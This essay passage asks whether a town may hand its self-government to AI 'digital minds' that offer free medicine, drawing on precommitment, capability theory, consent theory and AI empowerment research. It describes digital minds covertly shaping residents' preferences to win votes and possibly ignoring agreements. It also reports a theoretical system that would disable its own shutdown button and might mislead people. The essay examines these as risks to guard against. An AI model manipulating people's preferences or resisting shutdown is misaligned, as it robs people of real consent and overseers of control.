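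If persuasion fades as quickly as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, holding the two votes a year apart should remove much of the benefit of persuading residents the evening before the first vote. The digital minds could try again before the second, but they wouldn't know its date until the guardians drew it.

The cooling-off period applies Elster's test for the farm labourer. Suppose the digital minds let the old clinic close, and 9,000 residents approve in year five. If a year with a working clinic leads the 1,500 who approved only because they needed a doctor, and half of the 2,000 who had stopped caring about self-government, to withdraw their approval, 6,500 residents still approve, which is enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds. Because the digital minds have published their forecasts, residents on both sides would know which threshold suited them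 when they chose it.

A year without the services could also push approval up. Residents who miss the better medicine might vote for the transfer just to get it back, making the cooling-off period work like a threat. Preventing this would require a town clinic good enough for residents to manage without the services, and the digital minds might have to pay for it in advance. People who need the digital minds' treatments to survive should keep receiving them throughout, much as the Philippine bank let clients withdraw money in a medical emergency.

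### What the town gains by deciding early

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that some agreements are possible only while both sides are unsure who will end up stronger. The paper mainly discusses deals between great powers and between individuals, so applying its analysis to a town and digital minds is an inference.

In its main example, the United States and China each have a chance of winning a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so the value of $r$ units is $\log_{10} r$. If a country's chance of winning is $p$, its expected value is

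$$p \log_{10} 10{,}000 + (1-p)\log_{10} 1 = 4p,$$

which is as good as a guaranteed $10^{4p}$ units. At even odds that is only 100 units, so both sides would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. The surplus is what remains after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent between a deal and the contest:

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}.$$

| One side's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal |
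|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 99% | 879 |

New information can move the odds either way, but a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. The expected surplus therefore shrinks as the two sides learn more. At odds of 99%, the stronger side would insist on at least 91% of everything.

The town would be negotiating late by this standard. The digital minds have already forecast 90% approval, so they would give up a near-certain victory by accepting the rule. Residents would have done better to agree on it before anyone could make such a forecast. But the residents can still bargain, because the forecast depends on their accepting the free services, which they can refuse. They would lose much less by refusing while the old clinic is open than after it closes.

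Forethought worries mainly that people will make early agreements before they are wise enough. It cites the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people didn't understand what the vouchers were worth and sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought suggests tests of understanding, ways to void a deal that was unwise given what people could have known at the time, and caps on what anyone can commit, perhaps 10% of their future resources. A cap would suit the town because residents could hand over the power station and still keep control of the law.

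This worry is a stronger objection to an early transfer than to an early rule about transfers, because a foolish rule would delay each approval by a year or so, whereas residents who foolishly approved a permanent transfer would lose the town.

### When the early decision was shaped too

The digital minds could start shaping preferences before the cut-off date. They might encourage residents to choose gullible guardians, or suggest a cooling-off period just too short for most persuasion to wear off. Undue influence on a patient drafting her directive is a common concern in the articles Stephenson and colleagues reviewed. Residents may also have already adapted to years of poor medical care.

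The rule needs only a date before the influence that worries the residents has had most of its effect, since no date could come before every influence on them. Being used to a poor clinic may distort someone's view of the offer, but it doesn't distort it to suit the digital minds. Residents could also look for terms that both supporters and opponents of the transfer accept, because terms that please only one side are more likely to have been chosen for their result.

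Digital minds could also turn precommitment to their own advantage. If they predicted that residents would like the transfer at first and regret it in year eight, they could advise the town to protect its present good judgement by making withdrawal impossible. This advice would closely resemble the argument for the rule. The town can guard against this by binding itself only to wait and ask again, and never to a transfer.

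### When residents have learned something

The nobleman's document would override his later wishes even if he had changed his mind because he learned that his plan would hurt the peasants. Initial reward, which holds people to their starting preferences, has the same fault. The town's rule is milder because residents can still say yes. If five years of good clinics have taught them that the digital minds keep their promises, they should still believe it after a year's break, but a preference they held only because they had no other clinic should weaken.

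The test makes mistakes in both directions, because some adapted preferences will last through the year, as some addictions would, and some sound lessons may fade. After a year away from the digital minds' clinics, a resident might also misremember what the clinics were like, as former colostomy patients may have misremembered life with a colostomy.

Delay also does harm when residents are right to approve. If the exemption for life-saving treatment failed, a year without the services could lead to the loss of about 20 of the 200 lives in the earlier example. A shorter delay would reduce that loss, but it would also give adapted preferences less time to change back.

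The guardians could be allowed to shorten the wait when residents can point to evidence they didn't have before. The guardians would then have to decide, as the nobleman's wife did, whether someone has changed his mind for good reasons, but without her experience of living with the person.

### Enforcing the rule against a stronger party

Ulysses's crew could restrain him once they had tied him up, and the Philippine bank could refuse early withdrawals. If the digital minds ignored the rule in year five, the guardians couldn't make them leave, and the town might have no one to appeal to. Great powers face a similar problem because no authority above them can enforce their agreements, and Forethought discusses several remedies.

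One option is for both sides to gain power at the same pace, so that each can punish small violations by the other before either becomes dominant. This requires each side to see what the other is doing, and it does little for a town that is already far weaker. Residents of such a town could at least avoid giving up everything at once. If they handed over energy but kept control of land that the digital minds needed for new buildings, they could withhold the land after the first breach.

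An expiry date is another remedy, but Forethought points out that whichever side is stronger when an agreement expires can dictate the next one. Both sides may also spend the agreement's last years competing for a better position. So the five-year limit would protect residents only if they had kept their own clinic and council running.

Forethought also imagines an enforcer that both sides build together, much like a treaty bot. The town might instead ask rival digital minds to guarantee the agreement, if it could find some that wouldn't gain from breaking it. That seems more promising than relying on the guardians' authority, but the rivals could later make a deal with the digital minds at the town's expense.

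The digital minds could also bind themselves, as Schelling's general did. They might build a system that shuts down their own operations in the town if they hold a vote early or stay on after the expiry date. They would have a reason to do this if residents would otherwise refuse the free services. Forethought thinks advanced AI may make such commitments much more credible than they are today, but residents would still have to check that the system does what its builders claim, and they would probably have to rely on an advocate again to do that.

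## Protecting capabilities whatever people say they want

The town's rule would delay the transfer, but residents who kept voting for it could still give up control of local law. A stricter safeguard would guarantee certain opportunities to every resident, even those who no longer want them. The capability approach, which Sen started and Nussbaum turned into a theory of justice, gives an account of which opportunities to guarantee.

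### Opportunities and thresholds

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as voting or being well fed, and a capability is the real opportunity to do or be that thing. In Sen's example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat.

People can have money or legal rights and still lack a capability. Someone who uses a wheelchair needs more resources than other people to get around as easily. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, adds that women in many countries have a legal right to take part in politics but may face violence if they leave the house. In her view, they don't have the right in the sense that matters until they can use it.

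Nussbaum lists ten capabilities and argues that a society, however rich, isn't fully just unless it brings every citizen up to a threshold level of each.

| Capability | What people should be able to do or have |
|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and adequately housed |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, and make their own sexual and reproductive choices |
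| Senses, imagination and thought | Think and create, with an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear stunting their emotional development |
| Practical reason | Form their own idea of a good life and reflect critically on how to live |
| Affiliation | Live with and care about others, who treat them as equals |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature |
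| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy themselves |
| Control over one's environment | Take an effective part in the political choices that govern them, and own property and seek work on equal terms |

A society can't make up for too little of one capability by providing more of another, so better medicine wouldn't compensate residents for losing political control. They might still vote in national elections, so it's debatable whether the transfer would take them below the threshold, but 90% approval wouldn't settle the question.

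### A claim that doesn't depend on wanting it

Nussbaum makes these entitlements partly independent of people's preferences, because unjust conditions have often shaped those preferences. In her example, some motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little to keep the vote. She still thinks justice requires the vote but not the freedom to ride without a helmet.

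Suppose the average resident would sell her say in local law for $50,000 today, but for $50 after five years of free services. If the digital minds could buy control from all 10,000 adults, shaping their preferences first would save almost $500 million. Under a guarantee like Nussbaum's, the digital minds couldn't buy permanent control at either price, so they would have much less reason to drive the price down.

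The guarantee protects the opportunity and doesn't require anyone to use it. Nussbaum gives the example of the Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. A resident who finds politics dull could ignore the council for the rest of her life. But she couldn't abolish it, even if she had thought hard about the matter and nine in ten of her neighbours agreed with her. Stopping her for her own good would be paternalism, but stopping her because 1,000 other residents still want to govern themselves would not.

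### Who decides what goes on the list

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) rejects a "fixed and final" list of capabilities for every purpose. Measuring poverty and defining human rights may call for different lists, and he thinks people need public discussion to choose and weigh capabilities in each context.

Nussbaum replies that a theory of justice has to specify which freedoms matter, because freedoms conflict. For example, a company's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Sen told her in a public discussion that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. She answers that some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust in themselves.

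*Making Capability Lists*, a comparison of the two positions, also favours the philosophical solution over leaving the list to democratic deliberation. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it, so even he must assume some values at the start.

Preference shaping strengthens the case for settling part of the list early. If digital minds could steer the discussion, residents might conclude after five years that political control doesn't belong on the list. But people who write a list before dealing with such minds may leave out something they will need, such as protection from systems that model their personalities. Nussbaum keeps her list open to revision, so omissions can be fixed, but anyone who can shape people's preferences could also use revisions to weaken the list. The town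 could make it easy to add a capability and very hard to remove one.

Jaggar (2006) asks in *Reasoning About Well-Being* whether Nussbaum covertly relies on her own moral authority. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Jaggar also thinks Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. The worry would be greater if digital minds wrote the list, because they could favour capabilities they can easily supply. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* proposes justifying capabilities by discourse ethics, which tests norms by whether the people affected could agree to them in free discussion. But in the town, that would again require a discussion the digital minds couldn't steer.

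Nussbaum defends her list using John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for their own reasons. She keeps the items abstract so that each nation can specify them, since a free-speech law that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. She also separates justifying the list from imposing it, and would allow military or economic sanctions only in response to very grave crimes. On that view, digital minds with an excellent list could try to persuade the town to accept it but would not be entitled to overrule the town.

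These replies deal better with cultural difference than with unequal power. If a consensus formed after five years of free services, the services might have caused it. The threshold is vulnerable too, because Nussbaum wants each nation to set it in line with its own history and traditions, as *Nussbaum's political liberalism* explains. A town that had left politics to digital minds for ten years might set the threshold for political control very low.

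### When every option stays open

Digital minds could respect every capability on the list and still get their way. Suppose they leave the council, the ballot and the old clinic as they are but make sure nobody wants to use them. Any resident could still stand for the council, but none does, so the digital minds make the decisions the council would have made.

One possible reply is that capabilities have an internal side. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes them as combining "internal formation with external possibility". If a digital mind destroyed residents' ability to think about politics, they would lack the capability even if the polling stations stayed open. But Ruth, the councillor whom a digital mind turned into a cellist, could chair a meeting as well as ever. We could say that she lacks the capability only if we counted wanting to use an ability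 as part of having it.

A measure from information theory makes the problem precise. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 and called it empowerment. It builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If $A$ is a person's action and $S'$ is the state that results, their mutual information is

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A),$$

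where $H(S')$ is our uncertainty about the result before we know the action and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the largest value this can take under any pattern of choice $p(a)$:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

Suppose a resident has eight possible actions, and each leads with certainty to a different outcome. Once we know her action, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when she picks each action equally often, which gives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

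If shaping makes her pick the same outcome every time, her choices carry no information, because we know the result in advance. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, because empowerment is a maximum over every way she could choose, including ways she never will.

| Situation | Information in her actual choices | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| She picks each of the eight outcomes equally often | 3 bits | 3 bits |
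| She picks one 90% of the time and the others equally often | 0.75 bits | 3 bits |
| She picks the same one every time | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Someone has removed seven of the eight | 0 bits | 0 bits |

One advantage of using the maximum is that a way out counts fully even if the person rarely takes it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers someone with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If she acted at random, her choices would carry less than a tenth of a bit of information, but her empowerment is 1 bit because she has two distinct options. The pattern of choice that gives the maximum needn't resemble anyone's behaviour, and *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, notes that it differs even from the behaviour of an agent that seeks empowerment.

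Some researchers call the information in a person's actual choices effective empowerment. This measure would fall if shaping her preferences made her predictable, but it can't distinguish a resident who has lost interest in her options from one who no longer has them. It would also be 0 bits for a councillor who had voted the same way for twenty years out of conviction, so a system trying to raise her score would have a reason to make her waver.

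### AI that tries to preserve people's power

Several research groups want AI to keep people's options open without having to work out what people want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a double-blind test with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more than an untrained one that made suggestions of limited length. Participants accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained one's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant. All the tests used competitive programming problems, so they show little about decisions that involve people's values.

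The method could go badly wrong if digital minds applied it to the town. The assistant takes over any action it can predict, on the assumption that people gain little by doing it themselves. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could carry out a person's predictable actions automatically. A digital mind that treated votes this way would fill in any ballot it could predict, and it could make more ballots predictable by shaping people's preferences.

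An assistant can also empower one person at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated simple grid worlds in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. When the assistant was trained to increase the user's effective empowerment, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. In the town, digital minds that worked only to empower the 9,000 supporters of the transfer might leave the 1,000 objectors with less power.

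Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure closer to Sen's idea of capability. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate $C_g$, the probability that a person would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. Ignoring delay, eight goals that she is certain to attain give 3 bits. If she had only a 50% chance of attaining each, she would have $\log_2(8 \times 0.25) = 1$ bit. The measure therefore gives more weight to opportunities that people can rely on.

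They combine individual scores to protect those with the least power, and a parameter $\xi$ sets how strong that protection is. Suppose every adult in the town has 1 bit. If $\xi$ is at least about 13.3, no gain to the other 9,999 could make up for taking one resident from 1 bit to 0. This partly serves the purpose of Nussbaum's threshold, since it stops the digital minds from justifying one person's loss by everyone else's gain.

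Heitzig and Potham have worked out this system only in theory. They expect it to make binding commitments and to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But in most versions of their model, it would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also acknowledge that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour when doing so increased those people's measured power. The system would also need a list of possible goals, and an inaccurate list could make it overestimate people's power. Jaggar's question about who writes the list applies here.

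The measure depends on what would happen if a person pursued a goal, so it doesn't change if she stops wanting to. Like empowerment, it would stay at 3 bits for a resident who could attain eight goals and had lost interest in seven. But it avoids another failure of empowerment, which Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) found in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They imagine a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and an AI that can offer her one of two interfaces.

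One interface has seven switches and blocks every goal. At each of three steps she can flip a switch or do nothing, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. The other freezes the switches and lets her reach any of her goals, but allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would give her the switches. In the same way, digital minds could score highly by letting residents choose the colour of every street lamp each evening, without giving them any say over the law.

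### Keeping options in use

The town could require adults to use their practical reason, for example by spending one day a year hearing the case for and against the present arrangements and then recording a decision. This would keep residents in practice, and some might notice that they had drifted away from something they cared about. But Ruth could reflect all day and still endorse the cello, as the digital mind would have predicted.

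The requirement would take 10,000 days of residents' time a year, and many would rather spend the day on something else. It is the most paternalistic of the remedies because it is compulsory. The town could excuse people who object on principle, as the Amish object to taking part in politics, but a digital mind could then shape more residents into objectors.

In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that people need genuine opportunities for secure functionings, meaning functionings they can count on keeping. Someone who might lose her home next month is worse off than someone whose identical home is safe. If there were a 5% chance each year that the digital minds would withdraw their clinics, the clinics would have only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. Self-government is insecure in another way if nobody under fifty has ever chaired a council meeting,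 because younger people may not know how to run one.

To make these functionings secure, the town would have to maintain its own clinic and train some residents to run the council. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving AI a reason to help by making it assume that it may one day start acting at random or against people's interests. On that assumption, people would be better off depending on it less. Nobody would have to use the clinic or sit on the council, so this is less paternalistic than compulsory reflection. But residents would have to pay for both, and the town might have to stop them from taking risks they would gladly take, such as selling the clinic building. Security also wouldn't prevent a shaper from keeping an option available while influencing people so that they never want it.

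Watching for options that fall out of use would help with that. Suppose 60 residents stand for the council today and only 2 do in year ten. Their empowerment might not have changed, but the fall would give the town's guardians reason to investigate. They could ask whether the digital minds had tried to cause it, and whether interest returned after a year without the services. People also abandon options for good reasons, as most did with public telephones, so a fall in use can justify an inquiry but not an automatic reversal.

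Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a related way to monitor people's power, using two statistics from records of their behavior. One is how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and the other is how many of the possible goals each outcome satisfies. They warn against rewarding an AI for its score, because that would corrupt the measurement. The calculation assumes people are equally likely to hold each goal, so if shaping led everyone to pursue the same goal out of eight, and everyone achieved it, the formula would still give the full 3 bits. The guardians would therefore have to record what residents pursue as well as whether they succeed.

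If the digital minds got hold of those records, they could predict residents more easily. Acting on the results could be paternalistic too. If the guardians found that the digital minds had made people indifferent to the council, a campaign to make them care again would be another attempt to shape their preferences. Holding council meetings where people could easily drop in would be gentler, since people sometimes come to want an option by seeing others use it. Some residents would still find the meetings dull, as they might have before the digital minds arrived.

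## Consent by a whole people and by those not yet born

Any resident can decide for herself to stop going to council meetings, but the transfer would end local self-government for everyone. It would bind the 1,000 adults who still object in year five, and eventually people who haven't been born. Medicine has no equivalent, since nine patients can't consent to an operation on a tenth. Political philosophers have tried to explain why a majority might still consent for a whole community.

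### What a majority can decide

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke begins with free and equal people whom nobody may rule without their consent. They form a community when each agrees to join, and anyone who stays out is no worse off than before. From then on, the majority decides for every member. Locke argues that a single body has to move one way, and that if every decision needed everyone's agreement, absences due to illness or business and differences of opinion would soon break the community up. Members who want more protection can agree at the start to require more than a simple majority.

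The majority's right therefore comes from an earlier unanimous agreement, and it covers only the powers the community needs to serve the purposes for which its members joined. The objectors could say that they never joined a town whose majority could abolish its self-government. Locke also held that a legislature can't hand over the power to make laws, because the people only delegated that power to it, so the council couldn't approve the transfer by itself. A referendum would avoid that problem, but if the transfer turned out to be a mistake, no later majority could correct it.

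In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) reads Locke as holding that majority consent binds only the founders, who had all agreed to accept it. Later generations have to consent for themselves. Locke similarly says that a father can't bind his son by any agreement. But few people ever expressly agree to be governed, so the theory needs some other sign of their consent.

### Staying as a sign of consent

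Locke thought people consented tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or even travelling on its roads. David Hume rejected this in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume argued that someone consents by staying only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wages can't freely leave. Hume thought we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

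Silence can be consent. In an example from Simmons, a chairman proposes moving a board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented because they knew what he was asking, how to object and how long they had to do so. Simmons adds that objecting must be reasonably easy and must not do people serious harm. If the members could object only by cutting off an arm, their silence would not be consent. Likewise, if a resident can refuse the transfer only by leaving her home, staying doesn't show that she accepts it.

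Simmons suspects that Locke confused consent with acts that create similar duties. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having consented to them. By the same reasoning, a resident who uses the digital minds' clinics may owe the minds something, but she hasn't thereby authorised them to write the law.

In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) defends the older view. He once walked past a sign at a port terminal in Barbados stating that anyone who entered consented to a search. He went in only to reach the city, but he thinks he consented anyway. He also imagines a host who announces that guests who stay past ten agree to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who heard this but lost track of time and stayed until half past ten would still owe the money.

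These examples suggest that people can consent without intending to. But the port and the host already had the right to set terms for their premises. The digital minds couldn't acquire authority over the town by announcing that everyone there on 1 January consents to their rule, because they would already need that authority to set such a condition. Puryear also argues that staying can be voluntary even for people who can't leave. Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room and stays willingly because he enjoys the company, but his enjoyment doesn't give anyone permission to lock the door.

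Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that people can rebut. The 1,000 residents who vote no have presumably rebutted it. Davis also thinks that, for Locke, people expressly join a political society by seeking to vote in it. If so, the objectors may have agreed when they registered to accept being outvoted, though perhaps not to lose the right to vote.

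Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, considers reforms under which everyone would be asked directly for their consent, and finds them inadequate. Making people consent or leave is coercive, and he argues that the other methods wouldn't get enough people to consent.

### How large a majority to require

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock approach the same question in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by asking which voting rule a person would choose before knowing how the votes will go. They argue that the best rule minimises the total of two burdens. The first is the harm a person expects from decisions that go against her, which falls as a rule requires more people to agree and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises steeply near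 unanimity because each remaining voter can hold out for better terms.

An invented formula shows how the answer depends on the stakes. Let $k$ be the share of residents who must agree, and let $L$ measure how much a person could lose from a bad decision. Suppose her total expected cost is

$$T(k) = L(1-k) + \frac{k}{1-k},$$

where the first term is the expected harm and the second is the cost of reaching agreement. The total is lowest at $k = 1 - 1/\sqrt{L}$. If $L$ is 4, she should choose a simple majority. If it is 100 she should require 90%, and if it is 10,000 she should require 99%.

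Buchanan and Tullock similarly expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or basic rights. The transfer would put more at risk than an ordinary local law, so 90% approval might not be enough even if nobody had influenced it.

Digital minds could also make agreement much easier to reach by negotiating with all 10,000 adults at once. The next chapter of the book, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that if reaching a decision took negligible time and effort, a rational person should always support requiring everyone's agreement. Easier negotiation would therefore weaken one of the main excuses for overriding the 1,000. But some of them may object on principle and refuse any payment. If unanimity were required, one stubborn resident could then block medical care that would save 200 lives, unless the digital minds offered the care separately.

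### Free, prior and informed consent

The law on indigenous peoples provides the closest existing practice to consent between a community and a far more powerful party. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments should consult these peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that affect them or approving projects on their land. "Free" rules out pressure and manipulation, and "prior" means a government has to ask before it decides.

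The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and people disagree about what happens if an indigenous people refuses consent. Many governments read it as a duty to seek agreement in good faith, while many indigenous organisations read it as a right to refuse. Its wording on relocation is firmer, since it forbids moving people from their land without their consent.

The Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, took such a dispute to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In 1996 Ecuador had signed a contract allowing oil exploration on their territory without consulting them. According to the court's 2012 judgment, the oil company bypassed the community's own organisation to approach individual members, and paid some people to win over others. It also offered medical care in the area, but people reportedly had to sign a list to receive it, and the company then used the list as a letter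 of support.

Sarayaku's assembly refused, but some neighbouring communities signed agreements with the company, which caused conflict between them. The company went ahead with its exploration and left explosives buried in the forest. The court ruled that Ecuador had violated Sarayaku's rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. It based this on the failure to consult and did not recognise a general right to refuse. In an earlier case against Suriname, the same court held that the largest projects do require consent.

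The company's methods were crude compared with what a digital mind could do, but the clinic lists have a parallel in the town. The declaration's standard would require the digital minds to ask before the free services changed what residents could refuse, and to deal with the town's own institutions. The vote in year five comes too late to count as prior consent. But the practice doesn't settle whether a community may bind its own dissenters, and Sarayaku won its case only because an outside court could hear it.

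### People who grow up inside the arrangement

Suppose the transfer goes ahead with only 40% of adults in favour, and 2% of the adults are replaced each year. Of the newcomers, who grew up under the arrangement, 95% approve of it. If nobody ever changes their mind, the share who approve after $t$ years is

$$A(t) = 0.95 - 0.55 \times 0.98^t.$$

| Year | Original adults | Newcomers | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
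| 0 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 49% | 51% | 68% |
| 119 | 9% | 91% | 90% |

Supporters become a majority in year ten, when fewer than one adult in five is a newcomer. In practice the rise would start more slowly, because the first newcomers would have spent most of their childhood under the old council. But approval can climb from 40% to 68% without the digital minds persuading anyone.

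This approval is weak evidence that the transfer was legitimate, since children would come to approve of almost any arrangement they got used to. Among children who grew up with a town council, 95% might approve of that too. Hume observed that a nation slowly comes to accept even a usurper's family as its rightful rulers. People then consent willingly, he wrote, but only because they think the family has already acquired a right to rule.

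The newcomers' approval still has some value. They know from daily life whether the clinics work and whether the digital minds treat people fairly. They could also have disapproved, as many people who grow up under harsh governments do. If only 30% had approved, that would have been strong evidence against the arrangement, so 95% approval must be some evidence for it.

Upbringing influences everyone's political views, including those of the residents who grew up with the council. If that were enough to dismiss an opinion, nobody could consent to any government. It matters more whether the digital minds tried to win children's approval by shaping what they learned. Ammann's test of legitimate value change, which depends on how far people directed the change themselves, is hard to apply to children who had few earlier values to guide them.

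### One generation binding the next

In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to each generation only while it lives, so no generation may burden the next with its debts or laws. He used French mortality tables to work out how long a decision could last. In a society with 23,994 births a year, there would always be 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years.

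Jefferson argued that even if later generations are free to repeal whatever they dislike, repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. Reversing a transfer of power to digital minds would be harder still, because they would control the procedure for taking it back.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison warned that governments that expired on a fixed date might leave a gap with nobody in charge, and that people would fight over what came next. He also expected property to lose value as the date approached. A generation may take on debts that help its successors as well as itself, for example to repel an invasion, and Madison thought it fair that the successors should help to pay. Later residents of the town might similarly owe something for a hospital the digital minds had built, but they could pay for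 it without giving up their say over the law.

Madison's deepest objection was that majority rule itself needs everyone's assent. If silence never counted as assent, people would have to approve every law again whenever someone came of age. He may be right that ordinary government has to treat silence as assent, but silence is a poor basis for a permanent transfer, which ordinary government doesn't require.

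If 2% of the town's adults were replaced each year, half the original adults would be gone after about 34 years, so by Jefferson's reasoning the transfer would lapse then. If residents voted on renewing it, about 67% would be in favour. Jefferson's rule would protect their right to decide, but it wouldn't change how their preferences had formed.

### Whether a constitution binds its own authors

Some writers defend permanent laws as a people's way of binding itself, much as Ulysses did. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) cites Spinoza's comparison with the Persians, whose kings couldn't repeal their own laws. In the biblical story Spinoza refers to, King Darius signs such a law and then has to throw Daniel, an official he trusts, to the lions.

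Elster's doubts about the comparison came partly from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that in politics people only try to bind others. Elster also thought constitutions bind people less tightly than a savings account that blocks withdrawals. The residents who approved a permanent transfer would mostly be binding people who came after them.

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, argues that citizens who disagree about their rights aren't like Ulysses, who knows that the song will distort his judgement. In Waldron's example, a woman torn between religious views settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Months later she has new doubts and asks for the key back. Her friend can't treat her like a drunk asking for car keys, because she may be thinking more clearly than before. Waldron also points out that judges who enforce a constitution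 have to interpret it, whereas Ulysses's crew only had to follow instructions.

Waldron's argument weighs against any rule that treats later support for the digital minds as a kind of illness. It is weaker where residents have evidence that the minds influenced people covertly, because such influence would resemble the Sirens' song.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Stephen Holmes asks how government by consent can allow one generation to limit what later ones may consent to. He argues that some limits help later majorities govern themselves. Regular elections and free speech, for example, stop those in power from silencing the people who might replace them. By this standard, a rule requiring the town to vote twice is easier to defend than a permanent transfer, because under the rule later residents could still repeal or replace what they inherited.

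*Ulysses Rebound*, a 2025 dissertation, disputes the shared assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If it is right, later residents could be bound by a rule they didn't make. But we would need another reason why they should obey this particular rule.

### Those who would not otherwise exist

The transfer would also affect who is born. Suppose Mia's parents met while working in one of the digital minds' clinics. Without the transfer they would never have met, and Mia wouldn't exist. If her life is worth living, it seems she can't complain that the transfer made her worse off. After a few generations the same would be true of nearly everyone in town. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

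Later residents can have a complaint, though it would benefit the digital minds if they could not. Gregory Kavka described a couple in a slave-owning society who have a child only because a slave owner will pay them for one. The child's life is worth living and he would not otherwise have existed, yet selling him is plainly wrong. He can object to being owned without claiming that he would have been better off otherwise. Mia can likewise object to having no say in the laws she lives under.

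The digital minds can't rely on Mia's gratitude either. She may be glad that she exists, but she would have the same reason to be glad of any event that brought her parents together, including a war. The minds also can't justify the transfer by saying that it made her better off than she would otherwise have been, because without it she would not have existed.

### Ways to keep asking

An expiry date lets Mia's generation decide without anyone having to campaign for the chance. But if the town can no longer run itself by then, the date may produce the gap Madison feared. In *Constitutions as Chains?*, Chatziathanasiou favours limits and procedures for change that aren't too restrictive, and regards which approach works best as an empirical question.

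The town could also ask each person for consent at 21. This would follow Locke's view that people consent one at a time as they come of age, which he thought was why nobody notices them doing it. The town would then have to decide what to do with someone who refused. Sending her away would be coercive, but if her refusal changed nothing, the question would be a formality. Simmons mentions that a government could be legitimate for only those citizens who consented to it. Mia might then opt out of the digital minds' courts, though she could hardly opt out of their decisions about land and energy.

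Neither method shows what people would think if they had grown up differently. The town would need a comparison for that. Suppose a neighbouring town keeps its council, and young adults from each town spend a year in the other. If 5% of each group want to switch, upbringing probably explains most of their approval. If 40% of those from the self-governing town want to switch and only 5% of the others do, that would be much better evidence for the transfer. Forethought argues that even two alternative systems could allow comparison and healthy competition, whereas a single ruler could leave people with no way out.

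The outside town would have to be large enough to last, and the digital minds would have to avoid influencing its residents' preferences. They should also offer it the same medicine, since otherwise its children would be less healthy just so that the town could serve as a comparison. Even then, some young people might choose the digital minds' town because it was richer, not because they preferred how it was governed.

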